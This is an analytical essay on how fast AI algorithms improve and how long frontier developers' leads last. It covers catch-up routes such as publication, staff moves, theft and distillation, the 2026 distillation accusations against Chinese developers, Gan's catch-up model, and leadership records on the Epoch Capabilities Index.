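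These lines are noisy. In the full version of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, the rates for different levels range from about twofold to almost 30,000-fold a year, and several lines pass through only two or three models. One commenter suspected that two models with unusually wasteful training, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, were responsible for the result. When the author removed both, the weighted average fell to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold. Newer models may also do better on benchmarks because developers tune them for the tests, which would make progress look faster than it is.

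The three estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The threefold rate covers only pre-training, and its data end before reasoning models appeared. The sixfold rate includes some of those newer models and part of the gain from post-training. The 16- to 60-fold rates describe catching up, which is easier than leading because followers know that the goal is possible and can train on the leader's outputs. In an article for Epoch AI, Anson Ho, the first author of both the threefold and sixfold studies, now guesses that the rate for all training is about tenfold a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. For a secret breakthrough, the frontier rates seem more relevant than the catch-up rates, which include some of the copying that secrecy is supposed to prevent.

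All these rates also mix algorithms with data. Patel and Han's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) separates them by training small models on every combination of yearly public model designs and datasets from 2019 to 2025. At 10¹⁹ operations, switching from the oldest data to the newest cut the compute needed for the same performance 12-fold, while switching from the oldest model design to the newest cut it 3.7-fold. Switching both cut it about 15-fold, or 1.57-fold a year, well below the 44-fold expected from multiplying the two gains.

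These runs used about a millionth as much compute as a 10²⁵-operation run, and Patel and Han think that careful data selection may matter less for large models. They also argue that better designs helped mainly by making very large runs possible, which a small experiment can't show. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, also attributes most of the progress to data, but sees signs that new algorithms, such as the methods that made reinforcement learning work on language models, have begun to contribute more.

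### Turning a gain into months

A one-off gain can stand for a number of months of ordinary progress:

months = 12 × ln(gain) / ln(yearly rate)

The calculation uses logarithms because gains multiply from year to year. A tenfold gain equals about 25 months of progress at a rate of 3x per year, 15 months at 6x, 10 months at 16x and 7 months at 60x.

The formula assumes that the follower was level with the leader before the discovery, has the same compute, and keeps improving at the usual rate. It also assumes that the discovery reduces the compute needed by the same factor at every scale and that the follower never finds it. If a rival discovers the same method after four months, the advantage ends then, even if the formula gives a longer lead. A spy or a departing employee could also end the advantage by giving the method to a rival.

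The formula also leaves out growth in compute. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that training compute has grown about fivefold a year. If algorithms also improve threefold a year, effective compute grows 15-fold a year, and the follower reaches the leader's starting point after about 10 months instead of 25. The leader will have advanced by then, so it stays about 10 months ahead as long as both continue at the same pace. The 25-month figure applies only if neither developer can add chips.

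### A few large ideas or many small ones

Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote in 2025 that every frontier company regularly finds changes that make training cheaper, usually by a factor of about 1.2, sometimes by 2, and once in a while by 10 (quoted in Steven Byrnes, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, 2026). Published experiments also show many small gains and one enormous one.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reports ablation experiments, which replace one part of a system with its older version to see how much the new part contributed. The experiments measured how much more compute a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, needed to reach the same error after each replacement. Most of the modern parts had reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 2. The savings also overlapped. Together, all the changes reduced compute 7.9-fold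 compared with an LSTM, the type of network that transformers replaced, while multiplying the separate savings predicted a 21.7-fold reduction. A company with ten secret improvements of 1.2-fold each should therefore expect a total gain smaller than the 6.2-fold that multiplying them gives.

The transformer's advantage, by contrast, grew with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest error target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating the two curves gives the transformer a 77-fold advantage at 2017 compute levels and a 352-fold advantage at 2023 levels. The second change whose benefit depended on scale was a correction to how developers divided compute between model size and training data. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues had advised putting most of any increase into larger models. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues, who trained a model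 called Chinchilla, found that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion. This correction required no new type of network, but by 2023 it gave about a 3.7-fold gain. In their 2024 study, Ho and colleagues similarly estimated a two- to fourfold gain.

Together, the other changes the researchers counted gave only a 2.6-fold gain. Multiplying the three figures gives a total of about 3,360-fold, and the switch to transformers accounts for 72% of that on a logarithmic scale.

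The table applies the months formula to several of these gains. The figure for early reasoning models is Ho and Berg's estimate, cited by Epoch AI, and excludes the extra compute these models use to answer each question.

| Change | Gain in compute efficiency | Months at 3× a year | Months at 6× | Months at 60× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A typical small improvement | 1.2× | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Chinchilla correction, 2023 scale | 3.7× | 14 | 9 | 4 |
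| Early reasoning models | about 10× | 25 | 15 | 7 |
| Transformer, 2017 scale | 77× | 47 | 29 | 13 |
| Transformer, 2023 scale | 352× | 64 | 39 | 17 |

On these figures, a company that had kept the transformer secret in 2017 could have had a lead of one to four years, but Google published it. Developers could not have gained the 352-fold advantage with what they were spending on training in 2017, because it appeared only as training runs grew.

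The transformer figures are also the least certain in the table. The LSTM experiments used fewer than 10¹⁷ operations, so the 2023 figure relies on extending the curve across about five powers of ten. Epoch AI finds this suspicious because the relationship between gains and scale might change at larger scales. Researchers have also put far more work into tuning large transformers than large LSTMs, and better LSTM settings might narrow the gap. But when the study's researchers varied the difference between the two slopes by 25% in either direction, the transformer and Chinchilla still accounted for most of the total.

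If a few changes grow more valuable with scale, some of the yearly "progress" in the earlier estimates didn't require any new ideas. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives the example of a series of ever-larger transformers with a modern design. Their efficiency improves by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM but stays at twice that of a plain transformer.

Byrnes reaches a similar conclusion in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. He estimates that improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018, apart from the transformer itself, have together given less than about a tenfold gain, or 30% a year. He checks this against nanochat, a program that in 2026 matched OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 for $73, when the original cost roughly $43,000. He splits this 600-fold saving into 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from learning algorithms, 2.5-fold from fitting the software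 to the chips and 8-fold from better data. The split is guesswork, and Byrnes says he has no experience of training language models. He also has to assume that Amodei's figure of about fourfold a year includes some double counting.

A rare discovery would be more valuable if ordinary progress were slow. If learning algorithms normally improved by 30% a year, a tenfold improvement would be worth almost nine years of normal progress. Rivals could compensate with more data and chips, though. If their compute grew fivefold a year, that alone would bring them within about 17 months to the level the discovery first gave the leader.

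Evidence from other fields is mixed on how large single discoveries tend to be. In a study that Hernandez and Brown summarise, Katja Grace found that programs for chess, Go, physics simulation and several kinds of mathematical problem improved mostly in small steps, which formed a fairly smooth curve over several years. Sherry and Thompson, in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve* (2021), found much more variation across families of algorithms in general computing. In the 1970s researchers discovered 23 new families and improved 34% of the existing ones, and both rates fell in later decades, perhaps because some algorithms had already reached their theoretical limit.

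*Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (Yin and Wang, 2026) examines when new records occur in nine fields, including 385 AI tasks with 10,439 algorithms. Records come in bursts separated by long gaps, and the longer a field has gone without one, the longer it will probably wait for the next. Yin and Wang reproduce this pattern with a model in which people occasionally start again with a completely new design and otherwise improve the best existing design one part at a time. Each improvement moves the search on to another part, so records tend to cluster.

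The months formula assumes steady progress, so a follower might need much longer than it predicts during a dry spell, or much less time during a burst. But Yin and Wang count records without measuring their size, so we can't tell from their study whether one idea is likely to gain more than all the others combined.

All of this evidence also comes from public methods. A frontier company may have improvements that no outside experiment has tested, and outsiders can't tell from published research how large they are.

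### The case for one huge discovery

Byrnes (2025) argues in *Foom & Doom 1* that intelligence has a "simple(ish) core" that nobody has found yet, and points to the human brain as proof that such a thing can exist. He thinks this core would be the basis of a new type of AI that needs very little compute and doesn't depend on huge collections of human text. He expects that once an early version did anything impressive, turning it into an AI much better than humans at almost everything might take only 0 to 30 person-years of research. He reads the scenario *AI 2027* as assuming millions of person-years for the same step.

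Byrnes also cites the history of language models, though he calls it weak evidence. If core improvements since 2018 amount to less than a tenfold gain, then perhaps researchers quickly get close to the best that any given approach can do. A new approach would then also get close to its limit soon after its discovery, and if that limit were far above today's AI, the jump would be sudden.

The edge in this scenario would be far larger than any in the table. A hypothetical millionfold gain would equal more than 12 years of progress at threefold a year, or more than three years at 60-fold a year. Rivals working on language models could hardly close that gap by improving those models.

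The argument has two weak points. First, the brain proves that efficient general intelligence is possible, but not that its design is simple or that researchers are close to understanding it. Neuroscientists have studied the brain for a long time without finding a simple core. Second, even if the core is simple, turning it into working software may be slow. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* makes this objection, and the history of the transformer partly supports it. The idea was simple, but getting from the first transformers to today's coding models took years of larger training runs, better data and small fixes.

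Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, popularised the idea that a small team could build an AI that goes from unimpressive to far beyond human ability within days, weeks or perhaps months, using little compute. *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, an essay that criticises this view, describes the jump as going from the ability of one person to that of a whole civilisation. The economist Robin Hanson, who debated Yudkowsky on the blog *Overcoming Bias* in 2008, thought that intelligence depends on many separate tools and pieces of knowledge. He thought many teams would find the pieces and trade or copy them, and no single insight would put one team far ahead. Much of the speed in Yudkowsky's scenario comes from AI improving itself, which is separate from the gain from the first insight.

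The history of language models partly supports both Yudkowsky and Hanson. One architecture accounts for most of the measured gain in efficiency, as Yudkowsky might have expected. But it became powerful only with large amounts of data, many smaller improvements and enormous compute from several companies, which is closer to Hanson's view.

Leopold Aschenbrenner made a more moderate claim in *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He argued that the leading companies were already developing the key methods for human-level AI, including reinforcement learning and synthetic data. He also argued that within a few years these methods would matter more than having a computing cluster 10 or 100 times as large. A hundredfold gain would equal almost three years of growth in training compute at the recent rate.

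The lower end of Aschenbrenner's claim looks reasonable for a single method. Early reasoning models gained roughly tenfold, and Davidson and colleagues, whom Epoch AI cites, estimated in 2023 that individual post-training techniques were usually worth 5- to 30-fold. A hundredfold gain would probably need several such methods together, and because their gains overlap, the product of their individual gains might have to be well over 100. This doesn't contradict Aschenbrenner, who writes about breakthroughs in the plural. But if several methods are needed, a rival who learned one of the secrets would still lack the others.

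### Why new ideas still need compute

The main reply to all these arguments is that a developer needs a lot of compute to recognise a good idea as well as to use it. A change whose benefits grow with scale may look unremarkable in a small experiment, and *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* raises the possibility of algorithms that make small models worse and large ones better. For example, training a model as weak as GPT-2 to reason step by step would probably have been a waste of effort. According to Epoch AI, Alex Paino, who helped to pre-train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has also said that many ideas work well in small tests and then fail in large ones.

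The Chinchilla correction shows how the need for expensive experiments can delay a discovery. It required no new mathematics or hardware, yet it took two years. Byrnes suggests in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that the mistake had little effect until training runs became very large, and that finding it took a series of expensive runs. A small laboratory could have had the right idea in 2020 but been unable to show that it mattered.

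Compute also limits how quickly a company benefits from a new method, as the extreme model in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* illustrates. A company that discovered a method as important as the transformer might therefore have a modest lead at first and a larger one only after building several rounds of new data centres. Rivals could use that time to discover the method themselves or learn of it.

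This makes a sudden lead from a better kind of language model fairly unlikely, but other advances could get around the limit. Better training data, or better practice tasks for reinforcement learning, might raise capability without much extra compute. A new method might also give a huge gain at today's scale. Ho, writing for Epoch AI, thinks such methods are probably hard to find, since otherwise people would have found them already, but he doesn't rule them out.

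The reply is weak against Byrnes's view, because he expects the new kind of AI to need very little compute. Developers could then test ideas quickly and cheaply, and we could learn almost nothing about it from the scaling experiments on LSTMs and transformers. But low compute needs would also make it easier for rivals to catch up, because they might need only the idea, without the very large data centre that a method dependent on scale also requires.

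## How do rivals catch up with a new algorithm?

Rivals can read about a new method, hire someone who knows it, work it out for themselves, steal it, or copy the behaviour of the model it produced. Just learning that something is possible sometimes helps. A rival that learns the method knows how to train a model but still needs chips, data and time. Studying a model's behaviour shows a rival what good answers look like, but not how the developer trained the model to produce them. A rival that gets the weights has a finished model ready to run, but not the method for training the next one.

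| Route | What the rival gets | What it still lacks | Rough speed in one AI case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | The idea, often with settings and code | Chips, data, practical experience | 1 year |
| Staff changing employer | Ideas and know-how, including what failed | Code, data, chips | 2 years |
| Independent rediscovery | The same idea or an equivalent | The leader's refinements | 4 months |
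| Knowing that it is possible | A reason to invest | The method and the model | 4 months |
| Theft or leak | Documents, or the trained model | Usually the means to build the next model | 1 week |
| Distillation | The model's behaviour | The method and the weights | Hours to start, months to collect data |

### Papers and people

Google researchers published the transformer in June 2017, and OpenAI released its first GPT model, based on that design, a year later. Reproducing the network took far less than a year, and most of the time went into finding a good use for it. A paper makes an idea available to everyone, but it usually leaves out the failed experiments, the exact training data and the many small corrections that keep a large training run from breaking down.

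Departing staff take much of that missing knowledge with them. Dario Amodei and several colleagues who had worked on GPT-3 left OpenAI, founded Anthropic in 2021 and released their own model, Claude, in March 2023. Those two years included raising money, hiring people and getting chips, so an established company that hired the same researchers could probably have moved faster. California, where most of the leading American developers are based, generally doesn't enforce contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor. Trade-secret law still applies, but it protects files better than what employees remember. A company can limit the damage by telling each researcher only part of a method, though this also makes it harder for staff to improve the method.

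### Rediscovery, and knowing that something is possible

OpenAI previewed its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. It did not publish the training method, and it hid most of the model's intermediate reasoning from users. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a comparable model, in January 2025 and published its method. Another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, published a similar approach the same day. Mark Chen, then OpenAI's chief research officer, wrote that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1.

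The secret lasted longer than the four months between o1 and R1. Reuters reported in November 2023 that OpenAI had an internal project called Q*, and later that this project had led to the reasoning work. If so, OpenAI had the essential idea at least 14 months before R1 appeared, and for most of that time no public product used it.

R1 is also an imperfect example of rediscovery. David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, according to The New Indian Express' *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models*. DeepSeek later denied doing so deliberately, but said the web pages in its training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models.

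Video generation is a better example of how a demonstration alone can help rivals catch up. In February 2024 OpenAI showed clips from Sora, a model that makes videos from text. The public could not use Sora until December, so rivals had no large supply of its outputs to train on. The Chinese company Kuaishou released a similar model, Kling, in June. OpenAI had described Sora's general design without the details, and the basic type of network was already public. Kuaishou may also have started before February, so four months is only a rough estimate of its catch-up time.

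A demonstration helps rivals because it changes which projects are worth funding. Suppose a project costs $100 million, would earn $1 billion if it worked, and seems to have a 5% chance of working. Its expected return is $50 million, so a sensible company turns it down. If a competitor's demonstration raises that estimate to 50%, the expected return rises to $500 million. The company now has a good reason to look for a method, and to keep going after early failures, even though it has learned nothing about how the competitor did it.

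### Stolen ideas and stolen models

In 2024 American prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with copying hundreds of confidential files to a personal account while he worked with two companies in China. A jury later convicted him. According to the indictment, he began copying in May 2022, and Google did not find out until late 2023. The files covered AI chips and the software that runs large clusters of them, so they would mainly have helped a rival build a data centre. The New York Times reported in 2024 that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging system the year before and taken details of employees' technical discussions, but had not reached the systems that held the models.

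Stealing the weights would be more serious. A model with 100 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes. A thief with a one-gigabit-per-second connection could copy it in under half an hour, then run the model, retrain it for new purposes and remove its safeguards.

A leak in 2023 showed how quickly others can use a model once they have its weights. Meta gave approved researchers access to its LLaMA models in February, and someone put the weights online about a week later. Within weeks, outside developers had made versions that followed instructions, ran on smaller machines or handled images, according to an essay from West Point's Modern War Institute. But the weights did not include LLaMA's training data or the results of Meta's unsuccessful experiments. A rival that steals weights therefore matches the stolen model immediately, but has to make any further progress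 itself or steal again.

### How distillation works

To distil a stronger model, a rival sends it many questions or programming tasks, saves the answers and trains its own model to predict them word by word. The stronger model can also grade the weaker one's attempts, and the grades serve as rewards for reinforcement learning. Answers that include the intermediate reasoning are especially useful because the weaker model can learn the steps as well as the result.

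Training a model to copy another by using its outputs can be cheap. In March 2023, Stanford researchers spent less than $600 turning the smallest LLaMA model into an assistant called Alpaca, using 52,000 examples generated by an OpenAI model. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports that 800,000 examples from DeepSeek's most powerful model raised a small model's score on a mathematics test from 14.6% to 45.8%. DeepSeek was copying its own model, a common practice that nobody objects to.

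But rivals would not learn an efficient training method this way. If a developer found a way to pre-train models with a tenth of the usual compute, rivals could distil its model to make their own answer more like it, but their next pre-training run would still need as much compute as before. The developer can also keep its best model for its own staff, so that rivals have no answers to distil. It would give up the revenue from selling access, so this is easiest for a company that doesn't need the money or expects to gain more from using the model itself.

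A model can still help a rival's research in other ways. Anthropic accuses the Chinese company Alibaba of using Claude to build internal training infrastructure and investigate new model designs. A capable coding model can help any customer with such work, even one that never trains on the model's answers.

### The April 2026 memo and the companies' accusations

On 23 April 2026 Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent American government departments a memorandum on distillation (NSTM-4). In it he accused foreign entities "principally based in China" of running industrial-scale campaigns to copy American frontier models. According to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*, he alleged that they used coordinated proxy accounts, which hide who is asking, and jailbreaks, which are prompts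 that get around a model's restrictions. *White House accuses China of copying American AI models in ‘industrial-scale’ campaign* (Eadicicco, 2026) puts the number of accounts in the tens of thousands.

According to ASIS International, Kratsios wrote in the memo that distillation lets foreign developers release products that appear comparable on selected benchmarks at a fraction of the cost. That claim is narrower than some of the rhetoric around the memo, since a model could do this and still be much worse at other work. Kratsios also warned that the copies could lack the originals' safeguards.

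Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* reports that the government promised to share information about the campaigns with American companies, help them coordinate, develop good defensive practices with them, and explore ways to hold those responsible to account. The Next Web points out that the memo was a policy statement and imposed no sanctions. The day before the memo, a committee of the House of Representatives had approved a bill that would require the government to identify the developers responsible and allow it to punish them.

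OpenAI had already told a House committee on 12 February that DeepSeek was making "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American models, according to TechInformed. Later that month, Anthropic said in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that three Chinese developers had exchanged more than 16 million messages with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the developers allegedly used resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. One of the three developers, MiniMax, redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

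Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) cites much larger September figures from a new report in which Anthropic accused at least seven Chinese developers of secretly using Claude.

| Developer | Exchanges alleged in February 2026 | Exchanges alleged in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | not accused | over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | over 23 million, May to July |
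| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million, 14 days in July |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | accused again |
| Zhipu | not accused | over 3.4 million, June to July |

Alibaba's operators allegedly added the same instruction to every request to make Claude write out its reasoning before answering. Alibaba then trained several Qwen models on the results. Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly forwarded some of their customers' questions to Claude. Two days before the report appeared, the FBI and two other American security agencies had named six Chinese companies in an alert, according to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026).

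If each of Alibaba's exchanges produced 1,000 tokens, the total would be about 150 billion, only 1.5% of the 10 trillion tokens in a large pre-training run. But the number of exchanges is almost 190 times the number of examples DeepSeek used to improve its small mathematics model. The data would therefore be most useful in post-training.

China's embassy in Washington called the April accusations "unjustified suppression" of Chinese companies, and the foreign ministry said they were groundless. Scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai see the memo as a sign of American unease about China's progress, especially its open-source models. According to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, by July Chinese officials were defending distillation as a standard technique and saying they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but they made no firm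 commitments.

Critics also accuse the American companies of hypocrisy, since they trained their own models on other people's work. Fortune (2026) cites Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) also describes American developers building products on Chinese open models, and the American maker of the coding tool Cursor has acknowledged doing so. These points bear on whether distillation is fair, but they don't show that Anthropic's figures are wrong.

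### How much of China's progress does distillation explain?

Anthropic said in February that the rapid advances of these developers depended "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. It competes with the companies it accuses and supports restrictions on selling them chips, so it has an interest in this conclusion. Its records can show that someone collected answers, but not how much those answers improved the models. The February evidence against DeepSeek was particularly thin, since 150,000 exchanges is less than a fifth of the 800,000 examples used for the small mathematics model. The September figures are stronger evidence, but Just Security, which supports sanctions, concedes that the public record doesn't yet show how much any particular developer relies on distillation.

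Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft, a research group in Washington, gives the most specific estimate of how much distillation helps. He thinks that without it, the gap between the best Chinese and American models could almost double. Hindustan Times puts that gap at about three to six months. If Khan is right, distillation is very important, but most of China's ability still comes from domestic work and other routes. More than half of the leading AI researchers, measured by papers at the NeurIPS conference, are of Chinese origin.

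Zhang Yiming, the founder of TikTok's owner ByteDance, told staff in July that the company would not use distillation to improve its models, and acknowledged that this was causing it to fall behind. He also argued that a company using distillation could keep narrowing the gap with the leader but would struggle to overtake it. His account fits Khan's estimate, but it is limited evidence because it became public as a paraphrase in a Chinese technology blog and he may have wanted to justify weaker results.

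In *White House: Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3*, Stan (2026) reports that a White House official attributed the success of Moonshot's latest model to both distillation and banned chips, while Nvidia's chief executive disagreed. Even if both helped, it would be hard to tell how much each contributed. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) therefore separate home-grown ability from ability that comes from the United States through channels such as distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and returning researchers. They think distillation deserves the most attention because its influence may be large and it is relatively easy to reduce.

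Anthropic says that new defences have cut the data distillers collect by 90–99%, though perhaps not permanently, and might cost the company 5–7% of its revenue. If Khan is right, Chinese models should fall further behind in their next few releases. But Washington also announced tighter limits on chip exports in November, so a wider gap would not prove that reduced distillation caused it.

### The "idea fluidity" argument

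Captain Kyle Dotterrer of the Army Cyber Institute at West Point argues that algorithmic leads tend not to last. In an essay for the Modern War Institute, he uses the term "idea fluidity" to mean how quickly the central ideas in AI cross borders through papers, open models and the movement of researchers. He contrasts AI with nuclear weapons, which only nine countries have built, because enriched uranium is hard to get even though the physics of fission has been in textbooks for decades. AI chips are commercial products, so he expects both the ideas and the means of using them to spread. On this view, the advantage goes to whoever has the compute, engineers and organisation to put a new idea to work first.

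Dotterrer's evidence that ideas spread quickly is strongest for the period when the leaders still published. He lists the transformer, step-by-step reasoning in prompts, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, all of which were published by 2022. In March 2023 OpenAI left GPT-4's size, design, training data and training method out of its technical report on the model, citing competition and safety. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind, once among the most open of the large laboratories, was holding back strategically important papers on generative AI for six months. Dotterrer points out that yearly AI submissions to the main preprint server rose from about 12,500 in 2021 to nearly 45,000 in 2025, but that number could keep rising even if the most valuable methods stayed private.

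His own figures also suggest that one of the three channels has narrowed. Researchers became less likely to move between countries from 2019 to 2022. Nearly all of R1's roughly 200 authors had studied at Chinese universities, and almost half had studied only in China. China's success with R1 therefore seems to owe more to its own researchers than to people arriving from American companies.

R1 still supports Dotterrer's conclusion in another way. Secrecy at a few companies can't stop an idea from spreading if one capable follower prefers to publish. OpenAI, an American company, kept the method behind o1 secret, but rivals matched the model within about four months of seeing it. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, then published its version.

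But these examples include only secrets that came out. They support the claim that rivals usually find an equivalent within months once they can see from a product what to look for, which is narrower than Dotterrer's claim. They are much weaker evidence about how quickly rivals would match a method that a company uses only internally, or one that saves money without visibly changing what the model can do.

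### Gan's catch-up formula

The economist Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, combines all these routes in a simple model, which he uses to study agreements to pause AI. Let G be the capability gap. Each month the follower gains a fixed amount, a, from its own research and a share, d, of whatever gap remains. The second part is diffusion. If the leader halts, the gap changes each month by:

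−(a + d × G)

Starting from a gap of G₀, the gap after t months is:

G(t) = (G₀ + a/d) × e^(−d × t) − a/d

The follower catches up when G(t) reaches zero. This gives:

catch-up time = ln(1 + u) / d, where u = d × G₀ / a

The ratio u compares what the follower gains from diffusion with what it gains from its own research at the moment the leader halts.

To find u, Gan assumes that the follower was keeping pace before the halt. Both sides were then advancing by a + d × G₀ a month, so the calendar lead was G₀ / (a + d × G₀). Dividing the catch-up time by this lead gives:

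catch-up time / lead = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) / u

With a lead of six months and a catch-up time of 12 months, the ratio is 2 and u is about 3.9. Since ln(4.9) is about 1.59, d is 1.59 / 12, or roughly 0.13 per month. Diffusion supplies u / (1 + u), or about 80%, of the follower's initial progress.

Suppose the starting gap is 100 points. At first the follower gains about 13 points a month from diffusion and 3.4 from its own research. The gap falls to 59 points after three months, 31 after six, 13 after nine and zero after 12. The follower closes about 16 points in the first month and fewer than 4 in the last, because it has less left to copy as it approaches the leader. In the end it relies almost entirely on its own research. Without diffusion, it would need 29 months to catch up.

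If the leader keeps advancing at a steady speed, v, the formula implies that the gap settles at (v − a) / d and the calendar lead at (1 − a/v) / d. In the example, a breakthrough that doubled the leader's speed would increase the gap from 100 points to about 226, but the calendar lead only from 6 months to 6.8. However fast the leader moved, its calendar lead would settle below 1/d, or about seven and a half months, so a longer lead would require slowing diffusion.

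This depends on d staying constant, which is doubtful for a large secret breakthrough. A constant d means that when the gap is ten times as wide, the follower copies ten times as much each month. It would then need only about 28 months to close a gap of 1,000 points after a halt. But the follower might lack the chips or skills to absorb so much, or the leader might hide its best models. Theft doesn't fit the formula either, since stolen weights close the gap to the stolen model at once.

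Gan assumes a lead of four to eight months and a catch-up time of roughly 12 months. Both figures come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, rather than from measurements. With a four-month lead, diffusion would supply 94% of the follower's initial progress, and with an eight-month lead only 58%. In his full model, where research speeds up over time, d is 0.106 and the share is 81%. This is close to the 80% figure but doesn't confirm it, because the full model uses the same assumed lead and catch-up time. Measured lags between real developers would be a better starting point, but they don't show what would happen if the leader stopped.

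### Who gains when an efficiency method spreads?

When a new method spreads, the leader loses exclusive use of it, but rivals don't necessarily catch up. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects of cheaper training. The "access effect" is that more actors can afford to reach a given level of capability. The "performance effect" is that every actor, including the leader, can reach a higher level with the compute it already has.

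Suppose three developers can use 10²⁶, 10²⁵ and 10²⁴ operations for training, and a useful coding model takes 10²⁵. Only the first two can build it. If a method that makes training ten times as efficient spreads to all three, the smallest developer can build it too. But the largest now has effective compute of 10²⁷ operations, still ten times as much as the second and a hundred times as much as the third. It will probably be the first to discover what a model trained with that much effective compute can do.

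The largest developer gains even more if the method works better at large scale, as the transformer did. Small developers gain more if extra capability stops being useful beyond some point. For example, once a model can do all of a customer's programming, the customer has little reason to pay for a better one. There may be no such point in a contest such as cyber attack and defence, where the result depends on being better than an opponent.

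If a small company finds a better method and it leaks, rivals with more compute can get more out of it than the inventor can. Hindustan Times says that America's technology giants each have more advanced chips than all their Chinese competitors combined, so a method published in China could help American companies most. Dotterrer thinks the American advantage in compute is less secure than it looks, because Washington allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to approved Chinese customers in December 2025 and China is adding electricity generation much faster than the United States.

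## How long have leads in AI lasted so far?

OpenAI's GPT-4 was the most capable language model for almost a year after its release in March 2023. As of June 2026, no later model had stayed in first place for 100 days. The top companies have changed much less than the top models, with first place moving between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Most estimates put the best Chinese and open-weight models three to nine months behind the leading models.

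### What the Epoch Capabilities Index measures

Most of this record comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI calculates from more than 50 benchmarks, or standard tests. Few models take all of them, so a plain average would reward models that took the easy ones. The index instead uses the method of Ho, Denain and colleagues, which gives every model an ability and every benchmark a difficulty and a slope, and then looks for the values that best fit all the known scores:

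expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on that benchmark. The scale is arbitrary, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and places everything else relative to them.

Under this formula, raw percentages also become misleading as models improve. Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2. A leader at 160 should score 88% and a follower at 150 should score 50%. Once they reach 180 and 170, they should score 99.8% and 98.2%. The follower is still ten index points behind, but the gap in their scores has shrunk from 38 percentage points to less than two. Harder benchmarks delay this problem, known as saturation, but no index can separate two models that get nearly everything right.

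### How long models and companies stay in first place

GPT-4 led the index for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it on 29 February 2024. From then until June 2026, 17 models led the index, starting with Claude 3 Opus, and their median time in the lead was about seven weeks. The table lists the six longest leads. Its last column is derived from the release dates in Epoch AI's data.

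| Model | Developer | Reached first place | Days in first place | Overtaken by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 352 | Claude 3 Opus (Anthropic) |
| o1 | OpenAI | December 2024 | 98 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) |
| o1-mini | OpenAI | September 2024 | 96 | o1 (OpenAI) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | June 2024 | 84 | o1-mini (OpenAI) |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 61 | GPT-5 Pro (OpenAI) |
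| o3-pro | OpenAI | June 2025 | 58 | GPT-5 (OpenAI) |

Three of these six models lost first place to a newer model from the same company, so companies have held the lead for longer than individual models have. OpenAI led continuously from September 2024 to March 2025 and, judging by Epoch AI's scores, again from April to November 2025. It led for about 17 to 19 of the 21 months between the release of o1-mini and June 2026. The exact figure depends on whether GPT-5.2 overtook Google's Gemini 3 Pro in December 2025, which differs between two editions of the index.

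Anthropic then took first place in June 2026, when Claude Fable 5 scored 161 against 160 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, according to ProPakistani. That one-point difference is well within the index's margin of error. Epoch AI counts any increase as a change of leader, and says that several leads would be moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant increases.

Release habits also affect the figures. A company that releases a slightly better model every two months produces a series of short leads, while one that saves its improvements for a large release may produce a single long lead. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* notes that the jumps between leaders now come faster but are smaller than GPT-4's. The seven-week median is therefore weak evidence about how long a lead from a very large advance would last. GPT-4 is the index's best example of such an advance, and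 rivals needed a year to match it.

More companies have also come close to the top. The testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in July that six developers had a model scoring above 50 on its index, up from two in early June. The top three models came from different developers and were within three points of one another. Claude Fable 5 had kept first place since 9 June, but its lead had fallen from four points to one.

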